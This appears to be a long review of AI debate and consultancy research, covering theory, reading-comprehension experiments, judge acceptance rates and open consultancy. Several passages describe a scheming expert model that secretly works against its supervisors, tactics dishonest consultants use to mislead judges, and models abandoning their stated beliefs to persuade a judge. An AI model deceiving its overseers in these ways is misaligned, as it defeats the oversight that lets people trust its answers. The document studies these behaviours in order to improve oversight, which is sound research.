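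Against the flawed 100-step argument, the estimator can say that exactly one step is wrong and that each step is equally likely to be the wrong one. It therefore gives each step a 99% chance of being right and the conclusion a 0% chance. The prover cannot locate the flaw either, so it picks a step and claims that 99% is too low. It gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, which averages to zero. The dishonest prover would have to find the flaw to gain on average, so the estimator can defeat the argument without finding the flaw itself.

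However, a dishonest estimator can give the same reply to an honest argument with 100 sound steps. The honest prover would then gain only 0.01, because each probability is just one percentage point off even though the estimator is completely wrong about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. An argument has stability *ρ* if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρ* × *ε* of being overturned, so a lower *ρ* means a sturdier argument.

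Their example is the claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. For the claim to be false, a quarter of the favourable studies, or one-sixth of all the studies, would have to be wrong. Spread evenly, that gives each favourable study a 25% chance of error, so *ρ* is 4. In the 100-step chain, a 1% chance of error at each step can be enough to make the conclusion certainly false, so *ρ* is 100.

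Under the theorem, in a debate with *d* levels of subclaims, an honest prover that can answer every subclaim and has an argument of stability *ρ* can expect a score of at least 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup>, whatever the estimator does. For any prover, there is also an estimator that limits the prover's average score to that amount multiplied by the share of questions it answers correctly, plus a small margin. A prover that is right 60% of the time can score only about 60% of what an honest one can, even if it uses obfuscated arguments. Training a prover to raise its score should therefore lead it to answer correctly.

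The second part doesn't require stability. If a true conclusion has no stable argument, the protocol tends to reject it along with the false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prefer this error because it is safer.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, not for each one. The estimator may need more computation than the prover by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round, so each round must have few subclaims. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its construction uses the true answers, so it doesn't give a practical way to build one. The paper's first version had an error in its definition of stability, which the researchers corrected in a July 2026 revision.

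*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer protocol that removes some of these limits. The prover loses at once if its argument depends too heavily on a few subclaims. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities weighted by the structure of the argument. If a dishonest prover says that two-thirds of the papers on a subject support its claim when most do not, at least a quarter of the papers it counts as favourable must be misrepresented. One random pick has at least a 25% chance of finding such a paper, and ten picks have at least a 94% chance. If the prover says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single misrepresented paper could change the answer, and the opponent would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The protocol's guarantee covers each question individually, and honesty is the best strategy whatever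 the other side does.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if its only way to learn what a human would think of a claim is to ask. By their bound, a judge of the 100-step chain must check at least 80 steps to be right 90% of the time, even with an honest opponent's help. Dividing the chain into ten groups of ten does not change this, because the sensitivities of the two levels multiply to 100.

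It therefore remains difficult to tell a long honest argument from a long dishonest one. Commenting on a summary of Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computers to check mathematical proofs, where every step matters, and debate to handle conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence. The physics puzzles fit neither category well, because their arguments were in ordinary language, which a proof checker cannot process, and an error in any one of many steps could overturn them.

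## Reading-comprehension debates with a hidden text

The judges of the physics puzzles had no source to check a debater's claims against. Later experiments used questions that could be answered from a text the debaters could quote. The main ones drew on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, many of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. In its hard subset, most people given only 45 seconds with the passage chose a wrong answer, while people with unlimited time usually chose the right one.

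Debate researchers reduce each question to the right answer and a tempting wrong one. One question asks for the main concern of an alien ship that is carrying off a group of people. The right answer is to deliver them unharmed to its masters. The wrong one replaces the masters with bounty hunters, who don't appear in the story. The writer who had to defend it pointed out that the ship has more than one master and argued that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. Anyone who has read the story can dismiss this argument at once, but a judge who can't see the text depends on the other side to object.

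### Arguments alongside the story

In the first experiments, judges could see the story, and the arguments didn't help them. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to defend assigned answers, half of them wrong. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short extracts from the story. Writers earned 10 cents each time a judge chose a right answer they had defended and 50 cents each time a judge chose a wrong one, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

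The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question. They saw the story alone, the story with the extracts, or the story with the extracts and the arguments. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with the extracts, and 71.7% with the extracts and the arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions.

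Judges who reported reading the extracts were more accurate than those who did not, but reading the arguments made no significant difference. Of 91 judges surveyed, 21 had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them as too misleading. Ten extra words of argument made judges about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose an answer, although the arguments for right and wrong answers did not differ significantly in length.

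In the team's earlier study, each writer had argued without seeing the other side, so *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of rebuttals. Its 16 judges had done well in a trial, had up to five minutes per judgement and could abstain. With only the story and extracts, their final answers were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time. When they also had the arguments and rebuttals, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. When the payment scheme gave them more reason to abstain, they were wrong 13.3% of the time with the arguments and 13.7% without them. None of these differences was significant.

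### Human debaters and certified quotations

A judge who has the story can skim it and pay little attention to the debaters, so Michael and colleagues hid it from their judges. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges between February and August 2023. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlighted quotations to show the judge that they really came from the story. A consultant had twice these limits. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue, and could also ask questions.

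The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the final probability on the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who puts 50% on each answer and stops at once scores −1. One who puts 90% on one answer and stops at once scores about −0.15 if it is right and −3.3 if it is wrong, so the rule penalizes overconfidence heavily.

Judges chose the right answer in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies, a barely significant difference (p = 0.04). The comparison is imperfect because consultancies began only in June and the pool of participants changed over the months. Adjusting for differences between judges gave a similar result (p = 0.049).

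The two protocols differed more clearly in their scores, which averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. Consultancy judges were right about three times in four but tended to be overconfident, and on average they would have scored better by declaring 50% at the start. Consultancies took four rounds on average, compared with 2.7 for debates.

Dishonest consultants got judges to accept the wrong answer 40% of the time, so *b* is 0.40. If the assignments were close to even, the judges' 74% accuracy implies that *a*, the rate at which they accepted an honest consultant's answer, was about 0.88. In 91% of the debates, judges began with little idea which answer was right, putting their confidence in either one between 45% and 55%. Against a baseline of 50%, honest consultants raised acceptance of their answer by about 38 points and dishonest ones lowered it by about 10, so judges learned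 only a little from dishonest consultants.

The participants met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong, and their advice to one another shows some of the tactics dishonest consultants used. When the judge asks for evidence on the other side, a dishonest consultant can say that the story contains none. Appearing cooperative can also help, since a judge may wonder why anyone would have offered an answer with no support at all. Judges learned to ask for quotations from parts of the story that the consultant had avoided, or from random places.

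Michael and colleagues also tried OpenAI's GPT-4 as debater and consultant, again with human judges. Judges were 78% accurate in debate and 80% accurate in consultancy, with no significant difference between the two or from the human conditions. With GPT-4 as consultant, judges accepted its answer 74% of the time when it was right and 13% of the time when it was wrong. That gap of 61 points, against about 48 with human consultants, means that judges' acceptance tracked the truth better with GPT-4. The low *b* here comes from a weak advocate, since GPT-4 was unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers. It was also bad at finding evidence, and about a third of what it quoted in debates was text it had already quoted.

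The researchers read every human debate and consultancy that ended in a wrong verdict, roughly 25 of each, and noted why the judge erred, often finding several causes per case. In 52% of the consultancy errors, the judge failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debate errors, the honest debater did not present important evidence, and in 38% the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest side. In a third of the debate errors, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, so the debaters had no chance to respond to the judge's latest reasoning.

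Obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem here, unlike in the physics debates. The questions may have been easier to settle, since a short quotation could often decide them and the judge could press a debater for one.

### Model debaters and persuasiveness

By early 2024, models had become better debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues ran the hidden-story test mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 2.1. Much stronger models have since replaced all three. Debates lasted three rounds. A program checked whether each quotation matched the story, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and marked the result. The researchers told judges to trust only matching quotations.

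On other benchmarks, a model that had to defend a false answer would often admit that it was false, probably because its developers had trained it to be honest. QuALITY suited these models better because a long story usually contains some quotations that make a wrong answer look plausible, and the model can use them in its argument.

Human judges were right 60% of the time when they had only the question and the two answers. Consultancy raised this to 78% and debate to 88%. GPT-4-Turbo as judge scored 48%, 54% and 76% in the same three conditions, and 92.5% when it could read the whole story. The human results came from 21 judges and 47 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo arguing. Letting human judges question the debaters between rounds made no difference to their accuracy in debate.

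Khan and colleagues also found that human judges were more accurate when they were more confident. In debates without questions from the judge, discarding verdicts with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of those. High-confidence verdicts from Michael's judges had been less reliable. When those judges were at least 95% confident in a human debate, they were right 88% of the time.

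The consultancy results look different when split by assignment. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024), Julian Michael said that the model judge had believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Together with the judge's accuracy of 54%, this implies that *a* was about 94% and *b* about 86%. When human judges made errors in consultancy, the consultant was defending the wrong answer in at least 74% of cases, according to the error analysis. If the assignments were close to even, *b* was therefore at least 33% for human judges, and at most 44% because *a* cannot exceed 100%.

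| Consultant and judge | Accept right answer (*a*) | Accept wrong answer (*b*) | Truth-tracking (*a* − *b*) | Average acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human consultant, human judge (2023) | about 88% | 40% | about 48 points | about 64% |
| GPT-4 consultant, human judge (2023) | 74% | 13% | 61 points | about 44% |
| GPT-4-Turbo consultant, human judge (2024) | 89–100% | 33–44% | about 56 points | 61–72% |
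| GPT-4-Turbo consultant and judge (2024) | about 94% | about 86% | about 8 points | about 90% |

GPT-4-Turbo was an extremely trusting judge that agreed with nearly everything and barely distinguished true answers from false ones. In a debate it had to reject one side, which fixed its average acceptance at 50%, and its truth-tracking rose to about 52 points. Some of debate's advantage in this experiment therefore comes simply from preventing a credulous judge from agreeing with both sides.

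Khan and colleagues studied the effect of making debaters more persuasive. They had a debater write several arguments for its assigned answer, up to 32 in some versions. Another model, usually GPT-4-Turbo, read each argument without access to the story and estimated its own probability of choosing that answer. The debater used the argument with the highest estimate. Some debaters also revised their arguments after reading criticism. Neither method used information about which answer was right.

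The researchers then held a tournament among 20 debaters, with each pair arguing both sides of every question, and summarised the results as Elo ratings, as in chess. A debater rated *E*₁ should win a share of 1/(1 + 10<sup>(*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400</sup>) of debates against one rated *E*₂, so a debater with a 200-point lead should win 76% of the time. Each debater also got separate ratings for defending right answers and wrong ones.

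These separate ratings matter because persuasiveness alone doesn't measure accuracy. When a model debates a copy of itself, the judge is right whenever the copy with the right answer wins, so accuracy depends on the gap between the ratings for right and wrong answers. As debating improved, the rating for right answers rose faster, and the judge became more accurate. This held with GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 2.1 as judges, although the stronger judges were more accurate throughout.

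A likely reason is that the text contains more evidence for the right answer, and picking the best of 16 arguments tends to select good evidence. Stronger debaters used more genuine quotations, and longer ones, while weaker debaters more often made them up. The selection process may also have depended on the selecting model's similarity to the judge. When a different model, GPT-4-Base, selected the arguments, the link between the debater's skill and the judge's accuracy was weaker.

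Results from human judges give some support as well. These judges were less accurate with two less persuasive debaters, based on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. But this comparison used different questions, and the human judges were about equally accurate with both of these debaters, even though the model judges had rated one well above the other.

In consultancy, more persuasive models made the judge less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggested that training had already made the models good at defending right answers, so selecting among arguments mostly improved their defense of wrong ones. The judge's credulity may also be a reason. It already accepted about 94% of right answers and could hardly accept more, so a more persuasive consultant could mainly raise *b*. Michael likewise considered this credulity a weakness of the result. He added that debate still improved with the debaters' skill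 in a follow-up with a better-calibrated judge, which a later section covers.

### Evidence or better reasoning

Debate could have helped because hearing criticism improved the judge's reasoning, or because it brought out evidence that the judge would otherwise not have seen. The amount of evidence cannot explain the difference between the protocols, since Michael's human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average and the debaters only 3.5%. The relevant difference is that an opponent will quote the passage that a dishonest consultant leaves out. In both experiments, the most common problem in consultancy was the judge's failure to extract such evidence, which fits this explanation.

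Khan and colleagues ran the most direct test, with GPT-4-Turbo as both advocate and judge. They gave the judge the quotations without the arguments, the arguments without the quotations, or both. Accuracy was lowest with arguments alone, since a lying advocate could then invent things. Adding the arguments to the quotations made the judge much less accurate than it was with the quotations alone. The test did not include human judges, but 13 of the 16 who answered a survey said they relied mostly on the quotations.

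This is strong evidence for the hidden-evidence explanation, although choosing quotations is itself a form of argument. Each advocate picked the passages that best supported its side, and the judge probably benefited from that selection even without the commentary.

The results with a visible story suggest the same conclusion. In the experiments by Parrish and colleagues, extracts helped judges who could see the whole story, presumably because they had no time to find the passages themselves, but the arguments gave no further help. These experiments also differed from those with a hidden story in that the writers never had to answer a judge's questions or defend themselves for as long as the judge wanted. A cleaner test would show the same debates to judges with the story and judges without it.

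Results were also poor when the debaters had no hidden text to draw on. Khan and colleagues found that on nine of ten benchmarks, debate between copies of GPT-4, judged by another copy, did worse than asking the model directly. According to Michael, Kenton and colleagues got no positive results for debate on closed-book questions. Researchers still use the hidden story, as in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), but *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gave debaters no such privileged access.

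The case for better reasoning rests mainly on what a judge can infer when a well-informed opponent does not refute a debater's claim. The claim becomes more credible, even without a quotation. Michael and colleagues offered this as the reason their debaters needed fewer quotations than their consultants. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

Figures from *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) suggest that rebuttal has a modest effect. On easier QuALITY questions, the judge was right 73.5% of the time after one consultancy, 82.2% after reading separate cases for both answers and 82.5% after a debate. On harder questions, the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. Most of the gain came from having a case for each side, and rebuttal added less than four points even on the harder questions.

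Longer debates did not help Khan's model judges either. They were most accurate after one or two rounds, and GPT-3.5-Turbo became considerably less accurate as debates went on.

Letting the judge check facts made debate work less well in a small 2026 experiment with Meta's Llama models, the opposite of what we would expect if debate works by supplying evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote descriptions of three fictional worlds and 106 questions about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the relevant description and debated each question three times. A judge then read the debate and could check whether the description supported particular claims by querying another model that had the text. That model could answer only yes, no or not addressed. The judge was either a third copy of Llama 3.3 70B or a much smaller model, Llama 3 8B.

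| Checks allowed | Wrong verdicts, 70B judge | Wrong verdicts, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

Each figure comes from 318 debates, so the larger judge made 6 errors with no checks and 30 with two. When it could make 20 checks, it made no errors in 39 debates, but that is too few debates to show an improvement on the 1.9% error rate with no checks.

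The larger judge's accuracy without any checks is surprising, because Khan and colleagues had warned that a liar could invent an alternative story if the judge had no verified evidence. The liars in this experiment seem to have made little effort to do so. In one debate, about whether a blockade strengthened or weakened a country's economy, the dishonest debater accepted that iron output had overtaken the old bronze output but called the fact misleading. Neither side disputed the fact, so the judge learned this evidence from the hidden text without a check. Checking would probably have been more valuable against a more inventive liar.

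The checks did harm in two ways. In about 60% of the cases where checking turned the larger judge's right verdict into a wrong one, the judge had asked about a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater and been told no. For example, it once asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but did not mention whether there had been a dispute, so the answer should have been that the text did not address the claim. In about 80% of the cases where checking spoiled the smaller judge's verdict, the judge had confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then trusted that debater's conclusion.

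The first problem is largely a fault in the checking model, and better instructions might fix it. The second is harder to fix, because a liar can always say some true things. The timing of the checks probably made both problems worse. In the QuALITY debates, a quotation appeared while the opponent could still object that it was irrelevant or out of context. Here the checks came after the debate had ended, so the judge had to interpret each answer without hearing from either side.

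## What changes when the model chooses its side

Debate may outperform standard consultancy only because the adviser in consultancy has to defend a wrong answer half the time. A model in ordinary use gives its own best answer, which is usually right, so the comparison may overstate debate's advantage.

How much the even split matters depends on the judge. Let *q* be the probability that the adviser's answer is right. Using the acceptance rates *a* (for right answers) and *b* (for wrong ones) as before,

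accuracy = *q*·*a* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*).

When *q* = 0.5, this is the formula for even assignment. The trusting judge described earlier (*a* = 0.90, *b* = 0.60) and the guarded judge (*a* = 0.65, *b* = 0.35) tie there, but their results diverge as the adviser improves.

| Adviser is right (*q*) | Trusting judge's accuracy | Guarded judge's accuracy | Accuracy from accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
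| 50% | 65% | 65% | 50% |
| 80% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| 90% | 85% | 65% | 90% |

At *q* = 0.9, the trusting judge is 20 points more accurate than the guarded one, although it is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Accepting every answer would be more accurate than either judge, at 90%. A judge improves on its adviser only if it rejects more wrong answers than right ones, that is, if (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*) is greater than *q*(1 − *a*). The trusting judge does this when the adviser is right less than 80% of the time, and the guarded judge when the adviser is right less than 65% of the time.

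Accuracy is also an incomplete measure if the verdicts are used as rewards in training. Out of 1,000 answers from an adviser that is right 90% of the time, the trusting judge would reward 60 wrong answers and the guarded judge 35. But the guarded judge would withhold the reward from 315 right answers, compared with 90 for the trusting judge.

### Training an adviser to pick the convincing answer

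*Open consultancy*, by the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger (2024), is the best-known case for letting the adviser choose its side. Roger considers an expert model that knows more than its judge and may be scheming, meaning that it secretly works against its supervisors. During training, the expert picks an answer and argues for it, and its reward depends on how convincing the judge finds the argument. After training, the user adopts whatever answer the expert picks, whereas in regular consultancy the user follows the judge's verdict.

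The scheme relies on the truth being easier to argue for. If the expert's best argument for the right answer to a question is more convincing than its best argument for the wrong one, an expert that wants the reward has to pick the right answer, whatever its private aims. Regular consultancy needs the same condition to do better than chance, so Roger concluded that it is hardly any safer. Regular consultancy has an advantage when the two arguments are equally convincing, because it would still be right half the time, while a scheming expert free to choose its side could pick the wrong answer without losing any reward. Roger replied that a user who knew this about a question should toss a coin instead of consulting an AI.

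He also argued that open consultancy can beat debate if the expert cannot predict exactly what the judge will find convincing. In his model, how convincing each argument is depends partly on chance, and the right answer is only slightly more convincing on average. If the average is 0.1 for the right answer and −0.1 for the wrong one, each with a standard deviation of 1, a debate judge who picks the more convincing argument will be right about 56% of the time. In open consultancy, an expert that knows the averages but not the random part will choose the right answer every time, because that maximises its expected reward.

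This advantage depends on the expert being unable to predict perfectly how the judge will react to each argument. If it could, it would defend the wrong answer whenever that was more convincing, and it too would be right only 56% of the time. The model also assumes that an argument is just as convincing next to its rival as it is alone, which Roger acknowledged was unrealistic.

Akbir Khan, first author of *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs*, disputed this assumption in a reply to Roger's post. He said he could argue plausibly that the square root of 3 is rational or that it is irrational, and that a non-expert judge might accept either argument in a consultancy. In a debate, the judge would see both arguments and could accept only one, so much of the benefit comes from comparing them. Khan saw no reason to expect true arguments to be more convincing when nobody rebuts them. Where false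 arguments are more convincing, he preferred regular consultancy, because a scheming expert who could choose a side would mislead the judge at every opportunity. Roger agreed that debate would probably work better with very capable models, but he thought only experiments could show when, and on which tasks, the difference begins to matter.

The QuALITY results give each of them some support. As a judge of consultancy, GPT-4-Turbo accepted right answers slightly more often than wrong ones, so the truth had an advantage on average. But such a small advantage could easily be reversed on many individual questions, and a persuasive adviser would choose to argue for the wrong answer on those questions.

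Roger predicted that if researchers trained the expert by reinforcement learning, open consultancy would have a 70% chance of beating both regular consultancy and debate on QuALITY, and a 50% chance on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. He added that the judge should not treat the expert's choice of an answer as evidence for it. A judge that learned to trust the expert completely would give every answer full reward, so the expert would learn nothing more from training.

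### When the adviser's own answer is wrong

Kenton and colleagues ran an early large comparison of assigned and chosen positions, without training any of the models. They took 128 two-option questions from each of nine sets. Three sets came with an article that the judge could not see. Five, on subjects including mathematics, logic and science, gave the judge everything the advocates had, and one combined text with images. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued the positions, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and three weaker models. All of them are far behind current models, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

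When the models were assigned positions, debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. Kenton and colleagues also compared debate with letting the judge answer alone, which is a harder test. When the article was hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, but giving the judge the article helped more. On the five text-only sets with nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 did better with debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant change, and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse.

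The researchers built the open versions from existing conversations. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly, then selected the consultancies in which it had happened to defend the same answer. For open debate, they labeled the debater defending that answer the protagonist, and the other debater still had to oppose it. The model's own answer was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of those with images.

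In open consultancy, judges found the consultant about equally convincing when its answer was right and when it was wrong. This means *a* and *b* were nearly the same, so almost all the accuracy came from the consultant. For example, a judge that accepted 90% of the answers in the hidden-article sets, right or wrong, would be correct about 80% of the time without being able to detect errors. A judge that accepted every answer would do better, scoring 88%.

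Judges in open debate rejected the protagonist's wrong answers much more often than judges in open consultancy, but they also rejected more of its right ones. On the hidden-article questions, the protagonist gave so many more right answers than wrong ones that the second effect outweighed the first, and open consultancy was more accurate. On the other questions, the strongest judge was about equally accurate in both settings, while weaker judges did better in open consultancy. There was therefore good reason to add an opponent if the aim was to avoid rewarding the model's mistakes, but often no reason if the aim was to get the most right answers from it.

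These results do not settle the dispute between Roger and Khan. Gemini defended the answer it thought was right, whereas Roger's expert would learn to defend whichever answer persuaded the judge. Gemini's opponent could not choose its side and had to object even when the protagonist was right. Kenton and colleagues suggested a version in which both debaters could choose the same side.

Their error analysis also indicates why an opponent may not be enough. They read 12 logic-puzzle debates that the strongest judge had decided wrongly, and in 11 the judge had made a logical error of its own. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge failed to use that information.

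### A critic that may agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let a critic decide whether to agree with a proposer's solution to a problem. The critic and proposer ran on the same model. After two rounds of argument, a weaker judge that could see the whole problem ruled on whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

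The problems were 976 programming tasks, checked by running the code, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models. The table shows the judge's results without and with a critic, calculated from their reported error rates. The figures are approximate, particularly in the last row, where the consultancy run covered more problems.

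| Proposer and critic / judge | Proposer right (*q*) | Accept right answer (*a*) | Accept wrong answer (*b*) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 62.5% | 99% → 100% | 49% → 22% | 80.8% → 91.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 60.5% | 96% → 99% | 70% → 47% | 69.7% → 80.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 73.7% | 95% → 95% | 61% → 33% | 80.5% → 87.9% |
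| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B (code) | 67.7% | 93% → 95% | 42% → 42% | 81.9% → 83.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B (code) | 65.2% | 84% → 88% | 38% → 43% | 76.4% → 77.6% |

The critic clearly helped in the first three pairs and had no significant effect in the other two. The judge improved almost entirely by accepting fewer wrong answers. Unlike Kenton's opponent, which had to object, this critic didn't lead the judge to reject right answers. Because it was free to agree, it seldom invented faults. It objected to a right answer in at most 2% of the puzzles and in 3% to 11% of the programming tasks.

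Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that held in the successful pairs but not in the others. The critic had to classify solutions as right or wrong more accurately than the judge did when it saw only the solution. The judge also had to check the critic's claims, not just summarise them.

One programming task asked for a tree with a given number of nodes and a given total for the sizes of its subtrees. The Qwen critic pointed out that the program set its lower limit on the total too low. With three nodes, the smallest possible total is 5, but the program rejected only totals below 3. The Qwen3.5-35B judge had accepted the program when it saw no critic. This time it rejected the program after working through a case that neither side had tried.

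On another task, the gpt-oss critic correctly warned that the program would fail when the input was zero. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for zero, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. Claude Opus reviewed a sample of this judge's correct verdicts and found that the judge had done its own checking in 82% of those made without a critic but only 31% of those made with one. The successful judges did their own checking in at least 88% of theirs, with or without a critic. Nobody compared Claude Opus's labels with human ones, but labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large drop.

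Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and because the two conditions always held or failed together, the experiment can't show how much each contributes. Better evidence for the first condition comes from a test in which the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the stronger model that served as the critic. They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. The gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the stronger judge did better than the original without a critic and about as well with one. With a simpler prompt, the gain shrank to 7.3 points for the original judge and was no longer significant for the stronger one.

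Judges who saw only the proposer's solution and the critic's opening statement did about as well as those who saw the whole debate. A second proposer defending its own solution did not help judges as much as the critic did, even though it used a similar amount of computation.

It is less clear how much the successful judges relied on their own checking. The Gemini judge accepted 22% of wrong answers after a debate, and the Gemini critic had endorsed the same share. The figures were 47% and 51% for Opus, and 33% and 27% for the larger Qwen pair. Judges that mostly adopted the critic's opinion would produce similar figures. Adopting that opinion was a good policy here because the critic was always trying to be right, but the figures don't show how the judges would have treated a critic that was trying to mislead them.

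### Two advisers who are both wrong

When models choose their own sides, it is also possible that none of them defends the right answer, which assigned debate rules out. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported experiments in which two proposers each wrote their own solution and the judge could accept both, either or neither. GPT-5 mini argued and the smaller GPT-5 nano judged. On programming tasks, the judge accepted 30% of wrong solutions when it saw only the solutions, 39% when each proposer also defended its own, and 90% when the proposers debated each other. When both solutions were wrong, the judge's verdicts were 11% accurate after a debate and 62% accurate after separate defences.

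Elasky and Nakasako's explanation was that the judge saw two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concluded that at least one must be right. That inference is always correct in assigned debates with two options, but in ordinary use both debaters can be wrong. Experience of assigned debates could therefore teach a judge to rely too much on this inference.

In the later paper, Elasky and colleagues instead attribute the 90% figure to faults in many of the programming tasks. An automated review of the benchmark flagged problems in 646 of its 1,140 tasks. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including both ends, so 1 to 10 January should have given ten entries, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote sensible programs that produced ten, and the judge accepted them, but both failed the test.

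Faulty tests would inflate the false positive rate, but they do not obviously explain why it was so much higher after a debate than after separate defences of solutions to the same tasks. Debate may have helped the judge recognise good programs that the tests wrongly failed, in which case some of the apparent harm was an improvement. It may also have made the judge more gullible, as the researchers first thought. The two effects would look the same in these data, so it remains unclear how much danger two wrong debaters pose.

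### Arguing against a measured belief

An adviser that chooses its side may also argue differently from one assigned a side. Nemeth held the words constant and found that people responded less well to insincere dissent. With language models, researchers can ask whether insincerity changes what the model writes.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, studied this using moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. They asked four models 300 questions, repeating each one five times and then rewording it, and treated a stable answer as the model's belief. All four models gave stable answers to 145 questions. The models then debated each other and also acted as consultants, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

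Before some of these conversations, each model read a description of the judge and then chose a side. Carro and colleagues wrote the description to make the judge seem to disagree with the model's belief. On a question about punishment, for instance, a model that put duty above retribution might read that its judge was vindictive. All four models often abandoned their beliefs to suit the judge, but they rarely did so without a description. A model's choice of side is therefore an unreliable guide to what it believes if it knows whom it has to persuade. For the same reason, developers can't assume that an adviser's *q* will stay as high as its ordinary accuracy once the adviser is trying to win.

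The models were more persuasive when defending their beliefs, in both debate and consultancy. Carro and colleagues then showed GPT-5 pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for that model's belief and one against it. GPT-5 tended to rate the arguments against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence, even though they won less often.

The researchers suggest that defending something one does not believe takes more effort and produces a more elaborate argument, as it sometimes does in people. The judge's own opinions offer a simpler explanation for at least part of the result. In the simultaneous debates, where every model argued both sides of each question, the judge chose the same side of a question 84.5% of the time on average. It evidently had strong preferences, which the researchers had not measured. If the judge, Claude 3.5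 Haiku, shared most of the debaters' moral views, as another model with similar training might, a debater defending its own belief was usually defending the judge's as well, and could have won more often even with a worse argument.

These explanations would be easier to separate with factual questions and a judge whose initial opinion was known. The questions here had no right answers, so neither *a* nor *b* can be calculated. Still, the ratings count against the assumption that assigned advocates must argue badly, since a model's arguments against its belief looked better, at least to another model.

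### Expected accuracy and worst-case resistance

Someone deciding whether to use a particular adviser and judge together wants to know how often they will reach the right answer. An open design is the appropriate test because it includes the adviser's real accuracy and the kinds of mistakes it makes. The result applies only while *q* stays about the same. If the adviser is right 90% of the time in testing but 60% on harder work, the trusting judge's accuracy will fall from 85% to 70%, even if the judge behaves the same way.

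An assigned design is better for testing whether the judge can resist a wrong answer that someone is determined to defend. It also takes fewer consultations to estimate *b*. With an adviser that is right 90% of the time, 1,000 open consultations provide only 100 wrong answers, while an even assignment provides 500. Once an experimenter has measured *a* and *b*, the formula estimates accuracy for any *q*, provided that the acceptance rates carry over to open consultation. Kenton's results suggest that they may not, since judges accepted more of the wrong answers that the consultant had chosen itself.

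Assigned consultancy is a fairly mild test, although it is often described as a worst case, because a coin flip decides when the model argues for a wrong answer, regardless of whether the judge is likely to believe it. For example, a judge might face 100 questions. On 80 of them, it would accept 90% of arguments for the right answer and 40% of arguments for the wrong one. On the other 20, because of a common misconception, it would accept 50% of arguments for the right answer and 80% of arguments for the wrong one. In an assigned test, these rates average to *a* = 0.82 and *b* = 0.48, and the judge is 67% accurate.

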